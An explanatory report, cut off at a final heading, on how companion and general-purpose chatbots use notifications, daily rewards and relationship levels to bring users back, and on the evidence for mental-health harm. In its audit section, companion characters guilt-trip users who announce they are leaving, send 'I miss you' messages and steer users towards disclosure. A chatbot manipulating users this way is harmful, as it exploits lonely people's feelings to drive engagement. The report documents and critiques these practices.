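# Re-engagement notifications and mental-health harms in chatbots used for emotional support

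## Who uses chatbots for emotional support, and how the products earn money

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply to almost any message. People use chatbots mainly for searching and for work, but some also talk to them about a breakup or a bad night. An "emotionally supportive chatbot" is any chatbot that a person uses for comfort, company or talking about feelings, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose.

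Many makers of these products earn more when users return often and stay for months. That gives them a reason to send re-engagement notifications, which are messages meant to bring back someone who is not using the app. In some companion apps, the notification looks like a text from the simulated friend. Researchers and lawmakers want to know whether notifications and similar techniques also harm users, for instance by deepening loneliness or making the product hard to do without. Companies can tell from their usage logs whether notifications bring people back, but far fewer people have tracked users' health over weeks or months, which is necessary to find out whether notifications harm it.

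### Kinds of product

Companion apps are chatbots sold mainly as a simulated friend, partner or character. In Replika, a well-known example, the user creates a single companion, chooses its looks and sees it as an animated figure in a room. People use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, for many tasks, including emotional support. Wellness chatbots offer self-help for mental health. Wysa, for example, leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that aims to change habits of thought and behaviour.

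These labels describe how a company sells a product, and people do not always use it that way. Plenty of users confide in ChatGPT, and some users of companion apps are there for interactive fiction. The companion apps also differ among themselves. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, went through 30 of them screen by screen. Sixteen, Character.AI among them, let users create characters and share them publicly, so that a newcomer meets a large catalogue. Thirteen, including Replika, did not, and mostly steered the user towards one companion or a few, often under the name of girlfriend, boyfriend or friend. (The remaining app worked too poorly to classify.)

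### How common the use is

Published estimates run from 4% to 72%, and much of the spread comes from what the researchers asked, and whom.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census, for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use involved general-purpose assistants, which 68% had used, compared with 5% for products designed for companionship. These last two percentages presumably cover only the respondents who had used AI for these purposes. Use was more common among the young and far more common among people who already used AI heavily. All the respondents had signed up for a month-long experiment on talking with AI, so they may have been more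 willing to try it than the general public.

Estimates of how many American adults use chatbots for emotional support or companionship differ because surveys ask different questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. In that survey, 49% used chatbots for any purpose, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among adults under 30. A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), puts companionship at 4%. Three months later, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reported that 27% of adults who use the internet were "AI companion users".

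The Elon definition is much wider, covering anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Of the 1,000 such users Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, 32% to discuss feelings or things on their minds, and 20% when they felt lonely. Multiplying the last two shares by 27% gives roughly 9% and 5% of online adults, so the results are close to Pew's once amusement is excluded. Both surveys also match the British one on which chatbots people use. In Elon's group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI.

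The figure on teenagers that journalists and researchers quote most comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a report by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on technology. The nonprofit surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 72% had used AI companions and 52% used them regularly, meaning at least a few times a month. Its definition included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, but excluded homework helpers. Younger respondents may have found that distinction hard to make. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week (2025) that the number was so high that he wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with chatbots in general, though he still thought the true number was large.

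Narrower questions give lower numbers here too. When McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked 1,458 US teenagers in autumn 2025 what they had used chatbots for, 12% said emotional support or advice and 16% said casual conversation. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or a little under a third of all the children surveyed. The 72% figure is therefore best read as the share of American teenagers who have tried something companion-like at least once, not the share who rely on a chatbot for support.

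Adults who seek emotional support from AI mostly use general-purpose assistants, but researchers who analyze features designed to increase engagement have mostly studied companion apps. This mismatch matters for nearly all the evidence on notifications and rewards. Brigham and colleagues deliberately excluded ChatGPT and its competitors because they expected both the design and users' expectations to differ from those of companion apps.

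### Subscriptions, purchases and advertising

There are many companion apps, and most are recent. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five popular apps, cites a count of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. Brigham and colleagues counted 489 in October 2025. They searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend", which returned 881 listings. They kept apps that advertised a lasting social character, free-form conversation and generative AI, excluded characters built only for tasks, and merged the 70 apps that appeared in both stores. The two counts used different rules, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth, and neither shows how many people use the apps.

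Chatbot apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and a single app may use all three. Subscribers pay a fixed sum each month. Users can also buy single items, such as a picture of the companion or new clothes for it, usually by first buying an in-app currency such as gems. Advertisers pay to show users adverts. Of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues examined, 19 sold some form of enhanced chat, such as unlimited messages, for a subscription or in-app currency. Six gave currency to users who watched adverts. Three gave it for time spent in the app; one of these, Anna AI Sweetheart, gave a gem for every five minutes.

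Each source of income depends on a somewhat different user behaviour. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in time, messages, sessions or days active. Retention is the share of users who are still using it after a given time. Advertising income depends almost directly on engagement. For example, HiWaifu, one of the apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, plays a full-screen video advert every time the user opens a chat. In-app purchases also depend on visits, since users can only make them while the app is open.

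Subscription revenue depends mainly on retention. A subscriber who chats for five hours a day pays the same flat fee as one who chats for ten minutes, but costs the company more in computing. The heavy user is therefore less profitable, unless heavy use makes people more likely to renew. Companies that rely on subscriptions have a strong reason to keep people subscribed and a weaker one to keep them chatting longer each day.

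How much retention is worth is easy to underestimate. Take an imaginary app (all the numbers here are invented) that charges $10 a month and keeps 80% of its subscribers from each month to the next. A new subscriber pays $10 in the first month, has an 80% chance of paying in the second, a 64% chance of paying in the third, and so on. The sum of that series is the price divided by the share who leave each month:

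Expected revenue per subscriber = price ÷ (1 − monthly retention)

At 80% retention this comes to $10 ÷ 0.20, or $50. If a redesign, perhaps a well-timed notification, lifts retention to 90%, expected revenue rises to $10 ÷ 0.10, or $100, the same gain as doubling the price. Some of that revenue comes after the first year. Over the first twelve months, the same subscriber brings in about $47 at 80% retention and about $72 at 90%. Real customers also don't leave at a constant rate, since many quit early and those who remain tend to stay. Companies still have an incentive to raise retention despite both complications, and the incentive grows as retention rises, because going from 90% to 95% would double the total again.

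An app isn't harmful just because it profits when users return. A good piano course does too. Rauh and colleagues, following Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, define a dark pattern as an interface that alters how choices are laid out, or manipulates the flow of information, in a way that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare. This definition doesn't depend on the designer's intent, but it does require harm to the user's welfare, which is hard to establish. A screen recording can show that a cancel button is hard to find, but not whether a daily message from a simulated girlfriend leaves the user worse off.

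### How researchers measure the harm

Loneliness is the painful feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. A person can be lonely in a crowded house or content with few contacts, so researchers measure loneliness and social contact separately. Many measure loneliness with the UCLA loneliness scale, in which respondents rate how often statements apply to them, such as feeling that they have nobody to turn to. To measure contact, researchers can use the Lubben social network scale, which includes questions such as how many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month.

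Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot to manage one's feelings and being distressed when it is unavailable. On dependence scales, respondents typically rate how much they agree that losing access to the chatbot would upset them. Problematic use is use that is hard to control and interferes with sleep, work or relationships. A typical question is whether the respondent has tried and failed to cut down. A person can have one without the other. For example, someone may rely on a ten-minute chat every evening without sleeping any less, or stay up until three talking to a character that means little to them.

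*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use in 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the start, loneliness averaged 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, and contact with other people averaged 3.23 on a scale from 0 to 5. After a week of use, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 and problematic use 1.20, where 1 is the lowest possible score on both. Most ordinary users therefore score near the bottom of the dependence scale, though the average can hide a small group who score higher.

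Large surveys rarely have room for whole scales, so they usually use a single question instead. Common Sense Media asked children how hard it would be to stop using AI for a month. Of those who used AI, 20% expected it to be very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of those who used it daily. Much of that difficulty may be about homework. Elon University asked adults a narrower question, which was how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Among respondents who used AI companions, 24% said they would miss it a lot, which is still far short of a disorder, and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

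Surveys also cannot establish which way cause and effect run. In the Common Sense Media data, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Heavy use might make children lonely, lonely children might turn to AI for someone to talk to, or a third factor, such as a move to a new school, might cause both. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning participants to groups by chance. If half are assigned a chatbot that sends notifications and half one that does not, the two groups should start out alike on average, and a later difference in loneliness beyond what chance would produce can be attributed to the notifications.

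Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to different conversation topics, so their trial can test the effects of only those differences. They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, but participants' daily averages ranged from about one minute to nearly 28. They report that heavier users were lonelier at the end of the month, but because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, this result, like a survey's, can't show that heavier use caused the loneliness. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could have caused the drop.

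## How notifications and rewards bring users back

The two main ways an app can bring back a user who has drifted away are to send a message to the person's phone and to make them lose something, such as a reward, if they stay away. Social networks, mobile games and language-learning apps developed both methods before companion apps existed. Companion companies publish little about their own systems, so the clearest accounts of how notifications work come from those other businesses.

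### From permission to tap

On iPhones and newer Android phones, an app must ask permission before it can send notifications, and the user can withdraw that permission later in the settings. Twitter's *A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume* (2022) reports that the company's engineers judged notifications mainly by how many people used the service each day and how many chose to receive notifications. These measures can conflict, because one more notification may bring someone back today but may also lead them to turn notifications off. The company can then no longer use notifications to reach them.

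The companion apps Linky and Paradot, two of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, give users in-app currency for turning on notifications. The auditors also found notifications that were on by default, which they counted as a dark pattern.

The next step is a trigger, usually a period of inactivity. The company's server records when each user last opened the app and, after a set time such as a day, queues that user for a message. The trigger can also be a date, such as a birthday or an exam the user mentioned.

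Software then chooses the wording and the time. A simple system sends everyone the same text at six in the evening, while more elaborate ones learn from past results. *Is now a good time?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions work best over time, to decide when Twitter should send a notification. The method suits the problem because a badly timed message may not lead a user to turn notifications off until later. It improved retention in an experiment on live users.

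Companies also have to decide how many messages to send. *Push Notifications*, Yan's overview for engineers, suggests that engaged users may appreciate several well-aimed notifications a day, while less active users may prefer only a few. This is sensible advice for a news app, but in a companion app it would send the most messages to the people who already use it most.

The company's server passes the finished message to Apple's or Google's notification service, which delivers it to the phone. The notification appears on the lock screen among texts from friends and family, and it can also look as if a person sent it. Brigham and colleagues received notifications that appeared to be messages from the companion. Tapping one typically opens the chat, where the user can reply at once. The app logs whether the user tapped or ignored the notification, how soon they tapped, and what they did next.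 The company uses these records to choose later messages.

### How an algorithm picks the wording

Duolingo, a language-learning app, sends its learners a daily reminder to practise. Its staff write templates for the reminders, and software used to pick one at random. Duolingo researchers Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles replaced the random choice with an algorithm that they described in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020). No maker of companion chatbots appears to have published its method, so Duolingo's is an example of how such a system works, but Replika and Linky may choose their messages differently.

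The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, an account for general readers, compares choosing a reminder template to playing a room full of slot machines that pay out at different rates. A sensible player tries many of them and gradually moves to the ones that pay best. For Duolingo, each template is a machine and a completed lesson is the payout. The data Duolingo released with the research cover 200 million reminders, sent over about five weeks, and record whether the learner responded within two hours.

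An ordinary bandit algorithm is bad at choosing between notification templates for two reasons. First, some templates suit only some people. A reminder about a streak, the number of days in a row a learner has practised, makes no sense to someone who has none, so that template is "asleep" for them and has to be skipped. Second, learners tire of seeing the same text, so a template becomes somewhat less effective after they see it and recovers over time. An ordinary bandit would keep sending the template it found best.

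Comparing the templates fairly is also difficult. People with long streaks tend to practise whatever message they get, so a streak reminder would look excellent even if it did nothing. Yancey and Settles therefore compared each template only with other messages sent to learners who could have received it:

g = (r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₀

Here r₁ is the share of learners who completed a lesson after receiving the template, and r₀ is the share who did so when they were eligible for it but received a different one. The result, g, is the template's relative gain. The algorithm then subtracts a penalty for recent use:

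s = g − γ × 0.5^(d ÷ h)

In this formula, d is the number of days since the learner last received the template, γ (gamma) is the penalty at its largest, and h is the half-life, the number of days the penalty takes to halve. A template that the learner has never seen carries no penalty. Duolingo took the shape of this curve from its model of how people forget words. Finally, the algorithm turns the scores into probabilities:

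p = e^(s ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of e^(s ÷ τ) over all eligible templates

The value of τ (tau) sets how strongly the algorithm favours high scores. When τ is small, the algorithm picks the top-scoring template nearly every time. A larger τ makes it pick the other templates more often, so the company keeps learning about them.

Suppose someone learning Spanish has a current streak and is eligible for three templates. All the numbers are invented, with γ = 0.04, h = 15 days and τ = 0.01.

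| Template | Lesson rate when sent (r₁) | Lesson rate when another was sent (r₀) | Gain (g) | Last sent | Penalty | Score (s) | Chance (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time for Spanish" | 10.5% | 10.0% | 0.050 | Yesterday | 0.038 | 0.012 | 13% |
| "Keep your streak alive" | 41.0% | 40.0% | 0.025 | 15 days ago | 0.020 | 0.005 | 7% |
| "Five minutes is enough" | 10.3% | 10.0% | 0.030 | Never | 0 | 0.030 | 80% |

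The streak reminder has by far the highest lesson rate, but the smallest gain, because most of the people who practised after it would have practised anyway. "Time for Spanish" has the largest gain, but the learner saw it yesterday, so the algorithm will probably send "Five minutes is enough". If it does, the chance that it sends the same template the next day falls to 7%, and the chance that it sends "Time for Spanish" rises to 63%. If the learner breaks the streak, the algorithm can no longer send the streak reminder and chooses between the other two.

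In a test on Duolingo's users, Yancey and Settles found that the algorithm raised the number of daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%, compared with a baseline method. Both groups received reminders, so these figures measure the effect of choosing the wording better, not the effect of sending reminders. Duolingo counted tens of thousands of new learners among those who came back to their lessons, even though the percentage gains look small.

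A company that makes companion chatbots could use the same formulas and count a reply as the reward. The algorithm would favour whichever messages drew the most replies. A message that made someone feel guilty would count the same as one that cheered them up, as long as both got a reply.

### Messages written from the user's own conversations

Duolingo uses the same templates for thousands of people, but a chatbot can write a new message for each person because the company already has their past conversations. Many companion apps keep a "memory" of short notes about the user, such as "sister's wedding on Saturday" or "dreads Sunday evenings". When the trigger comes, the server can retrieve a few relevant notes and pass them to the language model, along with a description of the character and an instruction to start a conversation. The model might write, "How was the wedding? Did you give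 the speech in the end?" A second program can check the text for forbidden topics before the server sends it.

Choosing which message to send is harder when nobody has received the message before, because it has no track record. A company could instead score kinds of message, such as a question about an event or a complaint of being lonely, and leave the exact words to the model.

The most detailed public example comes from Meta. In mid-2025 Business Insider obtained training documents from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm working for Meta on a project known at Alignerr as "Omni". The project reportedly trained bots made in AI Studio, where anyone can create a character, to send users unprompted messages. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes a sample message from a film-themed bot, "The Maestro of Movie Magic", which wished the user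 a harmonious day, asked about new favourite soundtracks and offered recommendations for a movie night. Freelance workers used an internal Meta tool to simulate and rate such messages.

Meta limited the messages its chatbots could send unprompted. According to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*, a bot could write first only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days. It could send just one follow-up and had to stop if the user didn't answer. It also had to stay in character and avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user had raised them first.

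These rules prevent pestering and spare people who tried a bot once and lost interest. They do less for someone who uses a bot for support. If a user has talked to the bot about a divorce, it may bring the divorce up again because the user already raised the topic. The one-message limit applies to users who don't reply, so someone who does reply can presumably get more messages later.

Meta's commercial aim was explicit in the Alignerr guidelines, which Engadget quotes. They described the messages as valuable to users and as a way to improve "re-engagement and user retention". Meta confirmed the test, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether members of the public were receiving the messages. Replika and Character.AI had already experimented with bots that message users first.

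### What five companion apps send to a new user

The best evidence on companion apps comes from researchers who installed them and recorded what happened. Rauh and colleagues started with a list of more than 130 apps, narrowed it to those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the characters, and chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

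One researcher then followed a script to test each app on a factory-reset Android phone. In the first round, they opened an account and created a character. In the second, they tried everything available without paying, from settings to minigames. In the third, they bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it did when a user was away. They noted any notifications, then reopened the app and sent a message. Two team members independently annotated the recordings of the second and third rounds.

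They sorted the dark patterns into three groups. Patterns of information flow hide, delay or misstate something the user needs to know. Patterns of choice architecture make one option easier to choose than another, for instance with a large "subscribe" button and a tiny "X" to decline. The third group held patterns that fit neither description.

| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other | Total |
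|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

The total of 276 includes many entries that concern money rather than bringing users back, such as unclear prices or features that look free until the user tries them. Each app's total also depends on how many screens it has, so Replika, with 63, isn't necessarily worse for users than Nomi, with 50.

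However, all five apps used some form of what game researchers call "playing by appointment", a design that pushes people to return on a schedule. Some rewarded daily visits. The rest used other nudges, such as a notification or a character that expressed worry after an absence.

Linky used notifications most aggressively, sending dozens a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Linky also lets human users message one another, and the researchers could not always tell whether a notification came from a person or an AI character. A lonely user could easily take these notifications for interest from real people. They were also difficult to turn off, because the controls were split into at least four settings on two screens.

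An app can send an emotional appeal before the user has left. Claire Boine, a law researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, tried Replika and, about two minutes after downloading it, received a message that read "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" She described this to the journal Nature for a May 2025 article, which Scientific American republished as *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. This is a single account, and Replika may have changed since. The message came too soon to be a response to her absence, and was most likely a standard opening line for new users.

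### Daily rewards, levels and diaries

Notifications work only on people who allow them, but rewards inside the app give users a reason to return without a reminder. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day, so someone saving for a new outfit for their companion misses out on currency by skipping a day. Leftover currency also gives users a reason to return because they can't spend it anywhere else. Linky placed its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users collecting it were likely to see the offer to subscribe.

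Linky also includes slot-machine minigames and lets users spend currency to draw random cards of varying rarity. In both, users cannot know which attempt will bring a reward. Unpredictable rewards are good at keeping people trying, which is why gambling machines use them. According to the Scientific American article, some companion apps, which it does not name, use a similar technique in conversation by adding a random delay before the companion replies.

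The three apps that give daily rewards also track the user's "relationship" with a character as a level. In Paradot, users raise the level by earning relationship points. Higher levels unlock features, including greater "intimacy" with the character. Brigham and colleagues found levels in 12 of the 30 apps they studied, including seven of the ten with the most reviews. Some levels measured the user's bond with a companion, and others measured activity in the app, such as creating characters. In some apps, a higher level let the user request photos.

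Companion apps borrow levels from video games, where players usually understand that points are part of the game. In a companion app, the points represent closeness, so a user who stops visiting leaves both a score and, within the fiction, a relationship unfinished. Rauh and colleagues argue that this scoring contradicts the claim that such apps let people practise realistic social interaction, since friendships between people don't advance by points.

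Replika's "diary" gives users a reason to come back. In its entries, the character describes what it did and thought while the user was away. The character did nothing in that time, because a chatbot produces text only when a program runs it, but the entries suggest a life that continues between visits, much like a friend's social media posts. A user who reads that the character has been thinking about their last conversation may want to continue it. Some entries also appeared to steer users towards particular topics and encourage more personal disclosure.

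Near the end of the audit, the researcher told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel their chats, and Linky's asked "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's character gave a slightly guilt-inducing reply, then walked away. Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression. Researchers have studied replies to ordinary goodbyes, such as "I'm off to bed", much more closely. The pressure can come from fixed screens as well as from the language model. When Brigham and colleagues went to delete their Replika account, the confirmation screen showed the companion with its arms crossed beside the words "Is this the end?"

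The audit by Rauh and colleagues describes new users' first encounters with these apps in November 2025. Months of use might bring different messages, more elaborate memories or higher levels with other rewards. On Linky, the test account belonged to a man who wanted to chat with women, so other users might get fewer suggestive notifications. Each reply to the deletion message was a single output, and the models can answer the same message differently each time. Above all, the researchers recorded the apps' design and did not measure its effects on users.

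The team also disagreed about some of the engagement features, differing on 12% of the patterns in the "other" group, twice their average rate. They debated, for instance, whether it is manipulative to give users currency for inviting friends or to lock features until users reach a certain level. Many ordinary games do both. Brigham and colleagues were similarly cautious, and called such mechanisms "potential" dark patterns until further research shows how they affect users over time.

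### Assistants that write first, and the case for check-ins

General-purpose assistants have also begun to act unprompted. In September 2025, OpenAI announced Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepares daily updates based on the user's chats and interests. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented a personal AI agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". The goals such an agent knows about may include getting over a breakup. Neither company sells these features as companionship, but most adults who seek emotional support from AI use general-purpose assistants, so a change in how those assistants start conversations could reach far more people than anything a companion app does.

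The companies have a reasonable case for such messages. Duolingo argues that learning a language takes daily practice and that reminders help people keep it up, which is what most learners want when they install the app. The argument also applies to emotional support, because people who feel low often put off things that would help them, and a well-timed message could prompt someone to do a breathing exercise or call a friend. A check-in after a funeral could be kind, just as a neighbour's would be. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made a broader case, saying that chatbots will not cure loneliness but can encourage more meaningful interactions, according to SiliconANGLE.

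The case for re-engagement notifications is strongest when the company measures success by something close to what the user wants. Duolingo's measure is fairly close, since it counts finished lessons and its learners want to know more Spanish. A companion chatbot company that counts replies is measuring something further from its users' aims. Someone who wants to feel less alone might be best served by a message that prompts them to ring their sister and then close the app, but an algorithm trained on replies would score that message as a failure. The company could instead train it on users' ratings, a week later, of whether the check-ins had helped, but it would have to ask for those ratings, whereas it collects replies automatically.

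## What is known about the effects of notifications

Notifications could harm mental health by causing extra visits that cut into sleep or time with friends. They could also do harm without a visit, for example if someone reads "I miss you" on the lock screen and feels guilty all evening. Researchers have good evidence, mostly from health apps, that notifications cause visits. But no published trial appears to have randomly varied the notifications in a companion app and then measured users' loneliness, sleep or dependence.

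The gap matters because companions often start the conversation. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a study of people's actual chats with a companion, the companion wrote first on 217 of 430 days, with each participant's days counted separately.

### A small trial of a chatbot that writes first

The closest experiment is *ComPeer* (2024), which tested a chatbot designed to support students under stress. The researchers randomly gave half of their 24 Chinese-speaking students a chatbot that could send proactive messages, and the other half a similar one that could only reply. After each conversation, the proactive version looked for something to follow up on, such as a presentation the next day, and chose a time to ask about it. It also sent news of its own invented life, such as a trip to karaoke. Each student in that group received about 17 messages in a week.

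The messages nearly doubled use. Students with the proactive chatbot had an average of 19.8 conversations that week, compared with 10.6 in the other group. They started fewer conversations themselves (7.8 compared with 10.6), so some of the messages may have prompted conversations the students would have started anyway.

Stress fell in both groups, from about 24 on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 40 to 19.8 with the proactive chatbot and 17.2 with the one that only replied. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and with 12 people in each, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Students' sense of relief after chatting rose over the week only in the proactive group, but the two groups' averages for the week were identical. The researchers asked everyone to chat at least once a day, which would have hidden part of the messages' effect on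 visits. They did not measure loneliness or sleep.

The students' complaints point to problems that a stress score can miss. Three students felt more anxious when the chatbot described how hard it was working. Others got messages at bad times, including one about the chatbot's lunch that arrived during a lab experiment. The software paused for three hours if a student ignored a message, but it counted a request for fewer messages as a reply, so students who asked for fewer could still get the next one.

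### Sending or withholding each message by chance

Usage logs alone cannot show how many visits a notification causes. *A Conversational Agent (PracticePal)* tested a chatbot that supports treatment for depression in rural India. Patients made 277 of their 1,835 visits (15%) within an hour of a reminder, but some of them would have opened the chatbot then anyway. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, found more use on days when the researchers broadcast messages. But they sent those broadcasts early on, when the chatbot's novelty may also have increased use.

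Reply rates have the same weakness. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of an AI companion, found that users answered 22% of the companion's unprompted messages within an hour and 73% of its replies to them. People who have just written a message are already holding their phones, so we can learn little from the comparison about the effect of unprompted messages.

A micro-randomised trial solves this problem by randomising individual messages. Each time the app could send one, software makes a random draw and either sends the message or withholds it. Every participant goes through many occasions of both kinds, so busy days, bad moods and differences in personality should balance out. The effect of one message is then:

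Relative effect = share of "sent" occasions followed by a visit ÷ share of "withheld" occasions followed by a visit

In an invented example, 200 people take part for 30 evenings, and the software sends a message on half of the 6,000 occasions. Participants open the app within an hour on 600 of the 3,000 occasions with a message (20%) and on 300 of the 3,000 without one (10%). The relative effect is 20 ÷ 10 = 2, so a message doubles the chance of a visit.

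### Results from health apps

Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues (2018), in *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?*, ran an 89-day micro-randomised trial with 1,255 users of JOOL, a workplace well-being app. When a user was due for a possible message, the software picked one of six times of day and then sent or withheld a health tip with equal probability. Users were 3.9% more likely to record their feelings and habits in the next 24 hours if they got the tip. If 50 in 100 users would have done so without a tip, about 52 would have done so with one. The trial left out 62% of the people who had the app because they had not enabled notifications.

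A trial of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, found a larger effect. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) randomised whether each of 349 new users received a message at 8 pm each day for 30 days. Users opened the app within the hour on 12% to 13% of evenings with a message and 3.6% of those without, roughly a 3.5-fold difference. The gap narrowed from about nine percentage points in the first hour to about seven over 24 hours (about 35% against 28%), probably because some people opened the app earlier than they otherwise would have. The two trials also measured engagement differently. The Drink Less trial counted any opening of the app, while the JOOL trial counted only completed sets of ratings.

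Notifications that prompt more visits the same evening may not keep people using the app for more days. Bell and colleagues also assigned one group to receive a daily message and another to receive none. The median time before a user went a full week without opening the app was 11 days with daily messages and 7 days without. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers recruited only 598 of a planned 2,000 people, so they may have missed a real effect.

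App visits are also a poor measure of health. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, a micro-randomised trial in people with high blood pressure, notifications increased app use but did not increase short-term physical activity or reduce salt intake.

Mental-health chatbots show a similar pattern. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, offered 140 people in Hong Kong ten short scripted chats, one a day, on subjects such as stress and anger. They planned to randomise reminders, but a coding error prevented it. They sent no reminders to the first batch of recruits and daily emails to the second. People who got the emails completed 7.9 chats on average, compared with 5.1 for those who didn't. The difference is large, but the two batches may have differed in other ways.

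The benefit of such reminders depends on what the chats do for people. After ten days, people who had been offered the chats planned to do more for their mental health than people on a waiting list did, but they were not measurably less depressed or lonely.

### Phone alerts, attention and stress

Two experiments varied notifications across the whole phone and measured how people felt. In one, *Silence Your Phones* (Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn, 2016), 221 Canadian students spent one week with alerts on and their phones within reach, and another with alerts off and their phones out of sight, with half doing the weeks in the opposite order. The students reported more inattention and hyperactivity in the week with alerts. These reports fall far short of a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which requires a lifelong history of symptoms. The phone's position changed along with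 the alerts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The students also knew which week was which.

*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) compared four notification schedules among 237 smartphone owners in India over two weeks. One group received notifications as usual, the second in hourly batches, the third in three batches a day, and the fourth not at all. Participants could still open any app to check for messages.

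Delivering notifications in three batches a day worked best. People in that group rated their stress each evening at an average of 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.8 among those with ordinary notifications. They also reported better concentration. Hourly batches made little difference. People who received no notifications were more anxious than those with ordinary delivery, apparently because they worried about missing something. The researchers found no effect on depression or on feeling connected to others. They tested more than 25 outcomes without adjusting for that number, and they dropped the 31% of participants who completed too few surveys, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

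Frequent checking may matter more for feelings of overload than total time on the phone. Aalto University's *Stop fiddling with your phone* describes a seven-month study of nearly 300 adults in Germany. The people who felt most overloaded were those who kept returning to their phones for brief moments. Notifications encourage this habit, but feeling overwhelmed may also lead people to check their phones more often.

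### Why trials of daily chatbot use leave the question open

Several randomised trials have examined regular chatbot use, but in most of them the researchers decided how often people came back, which limits what the trials can show about the link between visits and mental health. Fang and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to use a chatbot daily. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment in which 296 students texted a peer, chatted with an AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games.

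These trials can show the effects of a given amount or kind of chatting, but not of commercial notifications, because the groups did not differ in the notifications they received. Someone who opens Replika to complete a study task may feel quite different from someone who opens it because their companion seems hurt. Required visits also keep people in the trial who would otherwise have quit in the first week, whereas a notification affects only those who respond to it.

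Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people went back to using AI. This is the strongest sign so far that ordinary visits to a chatbot can harm people's social lives, perhaps because they ask it things they would otherwise have asked a colleague. But 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and giving up every visit is a much bigger change than losing the few that a notification prompts.

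### Does a message from a "friend" work differently?

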